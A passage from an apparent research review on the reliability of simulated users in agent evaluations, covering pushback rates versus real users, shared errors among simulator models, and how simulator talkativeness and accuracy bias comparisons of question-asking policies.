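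That conclusion depends on how demanding a rejected proposal is. The researchers chose the ratio of 2 to 4, and they describe their user types as stress tests, not estimates of how common such people are. They also examined 16,596 sessions with an agent in commercial use. Where two automated judges agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted. Misunderstandings are therefore common in practice, but this doesn't show that real users answer questions or lose patience as the simulated ones do.

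### Objecting when the assistant is wrong

An agent can also learn from a user's objections, if the user objects at the right times. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real conversations in which an assistant clearly disagreed or agreed with a view the user had stated. A simulator read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. A language model then judged whether the real and simulated messages disputed what the assistant had said.

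Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of each. It reacted much more to whether the assistant was right, as judged by another language model:

| The assistant | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed and was right | 19% | 21% |
| Disagreed and was wrong | 24% | 49% |
| Agreed and was right | 7% | 16% |
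| Agreed and was wrong | 12% | 58% |

In the last row, the simulator often disputed the view it was supposed to hold. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant accepted a user's mistaken argument. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator explained what was wrong with it.

Other simulators came closer to people's sensitivity to disagreement, but some objected far more often than people did. Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of disagreements, compared with 21.4% for real users in the same conversations. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of objection closer to people's but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown restored the difference between its reactions to disagreement and agreement, mainly because it stopped correcting its own position, but it still disputed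 disagreements that the judge considered wrong.

These results have several weak points. Language models assigned all the labels, Huang had not planned the comparison by correctness in advance, and the conversations with disagreement differed in topic from those with agreement. The results also concern claims and opinions, not preferences about things like seats or hotels. If the pattern holds for preferences too, a simulated user will catch mistakes that a person would let pass. An agent that acts on a guess and waits for a correction would then look safer in a test than it is in use.

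### Agreement among simulators

Evaluators who guard against an unreliable simulator by running several and trusting the results they agree on will still miss errors that all the simulators make. *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested this approach on 60 survey questions in 12 countries. Six language models estimated what share of people in each country would choose each answer, and the study compared these estimates with actual survey results. All six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and checking whether the models agree cannot reveal this shared part.

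About 65% of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's estimate from another's. Disagreement among the models was also a better sign of a bad estimate for these differences than for single countries. A bad estimate of a difference showed more disagreement than a good one 87% of the time, compared with 71% for single countries.

Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if its error was larger than ten percentage points, after allowing for sampling error. Among comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid. Even after setting aside the fifth of comparisons with the most disagreement, the share was still 54.8%.

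The evidence comes from survey answers, and Zerhoudi notes that it still has to be tested separately on interactive tasks. Errors can cancel in those tasks too, though. If simulated users add ten points to both agents' success rates, the difference between the agents is still correct. The errors may not cancel in comparisons of asking policies, because a user who volunteers her preferences gives more help to an agent that never asks than to one that would have asked anyway.

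### What these errors could do over ten tasks

The comparisons with people cover single conversations, single replies or survey answers, so we can only infer how differences between simulated users and people affect scores over a sequence of tasks. The seat example from the first section gives an idea of the size of the effect. Asking a question lowers the score by 0.15, and knowing the preference adds 0.05 for each of ten bookings. Two agents remember anything the user mentions, but one never asks questions, while the other asks at the first booking if the user hasn't mentioned the preference.

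The table gives the total gain for four kinds of user. A talkative user has a 20% chance of mentioning the preference at each booking. An unreliable user is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the agent asked, and a wrong preference loses as much per booking as a right one gains. Each agent keeps the first answer it gets.

| User | Never asks | Asks once if needed | Advantage of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
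| Volunteers nothing, always right | 0 | 0.35 | +0.35 |
| Talkative, always right | 0.32 | 0.38 | +0.06 |
| Volunteers nothing, unreliable | 0 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Talkative and unreliable | 0.19 | 0.18 | −0.01 |

Talkativeness has a large effect because the agent needs to hear the preference only once. If the user has a 20% chance of mentioning it in each booking, there is an 89% chance that they have mentioned it by the tenth. Volunteering preferences can therefore look like a minor habit in a single-task test but remove most of the agent's reason to ask in a longer one.

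Perfectly accurate answers, by contrast, make asking look too valuable. When the user volunteers nothing, they raise the advantage of asking from 0.15 to 0.35. The simulated user in ActiveWebPref resembles the first row. If real users are closer to the third or fourth row, such a test will favour asking too strongly. A simulator that volunteers all its information will instead favour not asking. None of these studies measured how often real people mention a lasting preference without being asked.

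Invented answers could cause a further problem in a test where agents remember earlier sessions. In PersonaCUABench, the simulated user's made-up request to confirm by message before hiring spoiled one task, but an agent with a good memory might apply it to every later hire. If the evaluator's hidden profile contains no such preference, that agent loses value each time and does worse than one that forgets the answer. The simulator might also invent a different answer a few sessions later, which the agent could mistake for preference drift.

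An evaluator can prevent this by adding each new answer to the hidden profile before the next task and scoring later tasks against the updated profile. Alternatively, the evaluator can let the simulated user reveal only what is already in the profile, but it will then reply "no preference" more often than a real person would.

Errors could also build up unevenly between groups of people. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent took the right kind of action with a wrong detail in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The study doesn't establish whether the agent misread the speakers or the speakers gave the wrong detail. Either way, if an agent stored these wrong details, the gap could grow with each task.

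### The case for simulated users

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, which measured these faults, still concludes that simulators are valuable for fast, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons of models. It recommends comparing many agents in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain. The evaluator should report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

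Simulated users are also cheap. In PersonaCUABench, answering questions and judging the results cost an estimated $202 for all nine agents, not counting the opening requests, while running the eight agents with a published price cost about $4,700. An evaluator can therefore afford to repeat a test with several simulators, or with a more talkative or less reliable version of the same one.

Repeatability also makes failures easier to explain. Li and colleagues reused the same opening requests and changed only whether GPT-6 Astra was required to ask questions, so they could trace five new failures to particular answers.

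Some findings hardly depend on the quality of the simulated user's answers. The default agents in ATRBench asked almost nothing about lasting preferences, which faults in the replies could not explain. The gap between those agents and the oracle was also more than 60 points, while changing the simulator in τ-bench moved scores by only 9 points.

A difference of two or three points between asking policies needs more evidence. The evaluator could first record a modest number of real users over several sessions and count how often they volunteer a preference, refuse a question or give an answer they later contradict. Running the same policies with simulated users set to the low and high ends of those rates would show whether the ranking depends on the rates. If it does, the next step is to test those policies with people.
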